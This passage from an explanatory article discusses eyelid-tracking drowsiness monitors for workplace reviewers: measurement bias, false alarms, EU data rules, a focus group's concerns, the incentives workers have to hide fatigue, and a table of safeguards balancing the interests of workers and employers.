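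Apparent ethnicity is also an imperfect stand-in for skin tone or eye shape, and the audit did not examine age or eyelid conditions. A single threshold for the eye aspect ratio could make people with naturally narrower eyes look drowsy, and someone with ptosis, a drooping upper eyelid, could trigger the alarm all day. A personal baseline should reduce both problems, but it would not help with the older drivers in Cai and colleagues' experiment, whose blinks barely changed when they were short of sleep.

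False alarms matter as much as missed drowsiness when alarms have consequences at work. If the software wrongly flags 5 percent of the time windows in which one reviewer is alert and 10 percent of another's, the first gets about five false alarms in an ordinary shift and the second about nine. A manager who compares the totals could conclude that the second reviewer sleeps badly.

Testing for these differences requires data on characteristics such as ethnicity, which the GDPR normally restricts. The European Union's 2026 regulation allows providers and employers to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases, when strictly necessary and with safeguards.

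### Why people might hide their sleepiness

The University of Essex focus group, part of a project called EyeWarn, discussed an imaginary logistics company that tracks the eyes of its office staff, warehouse workers and drivers. The five participants were specialists in fields such as workplace safety, data protection and investment, so their views may not reflect those of workers. They cautiously accepted monitoring in safety-critical jobs only if there was strong evidence that it works. They rejected covert surveillance and any use of the results for discipline.

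They also expected workers to adapt their behaviour to influence the system. A reviewer could do this by sitting where the screen reflects in their glasses or turning away whenever they feel sleepy.

Punishing reviewers for being tired gives them more reason to hide it. Suppose a reviewer would lose €100 in pay by admitting that they are too tired to continue. They think that staying silent carries a one in 50 chance of a mistake that would cost them €2,000, an average loss of €40. A reviewer who considers only the money will keep working. If a camera alarm also costs them €100, they have a reason to defeat the camera as well.

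Raising the penalty for mistakes to €10,000 would make hiding sleepiness cost reviewers more than reporting it, but it would also encourage them to hide mistakes. A more direct solution is to pay reviewers who report sleepiness for the rest of their shift, so that they don't lose pay by reporting it.

Fear would also make the monitor less accurate. An employer needs honest KSS ratings to decide which sessions to use as alert baselines and whether an alarm was correct. If reviewers all report a 3 because a 7 costs them money, the software may treat drowsy sessions as normal.

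The focus group's deeper worry was that employers would treat fatigue caused by the work as a personal failing. If most of a team has drooping eyelids at four in the morning, the cause is more likely to be the roster than the reviewers' character. The participants thought the system might be most useful for finding such patterns and redesigning the work. They also considered it unfair to monitor workers but not managers.

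### The employer's case

Other people's safety is at stake as well as reviewers' privacy. If a control-room operator falls asleep, people near the vehicles bear a risk they have not agreed to. Many pilots report microsleeps, which suggests that sleepiness on duty also happens in closely regulated work.

An employer cannot rely entirely on self-reports of sleepiness. In the road study that *Drowsiness Metrics and Thresholds* analysed, drivers' own ratings missed many drowsy periods. A reviewer who wants to finish the shift may also understate their sleepiness, even without the threat of punishment. But eyelid measures miss sleepiness too, so a camera is best justified as an addition to self-reports.

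The employer still has to show that monitoring is necessary, which is difficult while no one has tested whether eyelid measures are linked to missed faults in review work. The case for monitoring is strongest when reviewers supervise dangerous equipment in real time and weakest when they approve reversible changes during the day. For those approvals, seeded test items and a second reviewer would provide more relevant evidence without recording anyone's face.

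### Safeguards for both sides

The focus group wanted limited access to the data, a clear explanation of its consequences, and a right to challenge the results. The European Commission asks for similar restraint from employers who use the safety exception to the ban on emotion recognition, including limiting how long and on whom they use a system, and consulting workers where national procedures require it. Employers also have legitimate needs, such as being able to act before a dispute is settled. The following table lists proposed ways to combine these protections with the employer's needs.

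| Issue | Protection for the reviewer | What the employer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No use in pay, appraisal or discipline | Take a sleepy person off a dangerous task at once |
| Access | The reviewer sees alarms first, and managers normally see only team totals | Alert the shift leader if the reviewer does not respond |
| Storage | Immediate deletion of most video, and of closure times after a few weeks | Keep records longer after a serious accident |
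| Disputed alarms | A right to have a person check the alarm | Hold irreversible actions until the check is complete |
| Lost shifts | Full pay after an honest report of sleepiness | Change the roster or offer a medical referral if reports are frequent |
| Unequal accuracy | Tests by group, and an alternative for people whose eyes the camera measures badly | Require another check of alertness from those people |

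The hardest conflict is over how the eyelid record is used after an accident. Investigators will want it, but reviewers who expect it to count against them have a reason to defeat the camera beforehand. An employer could give the record to an independent investigator who is allowed to use it to explain the accident but not to recommend discipline. A court might still order its disclosure, and the employer should tell reviewers this before switching on the camera.
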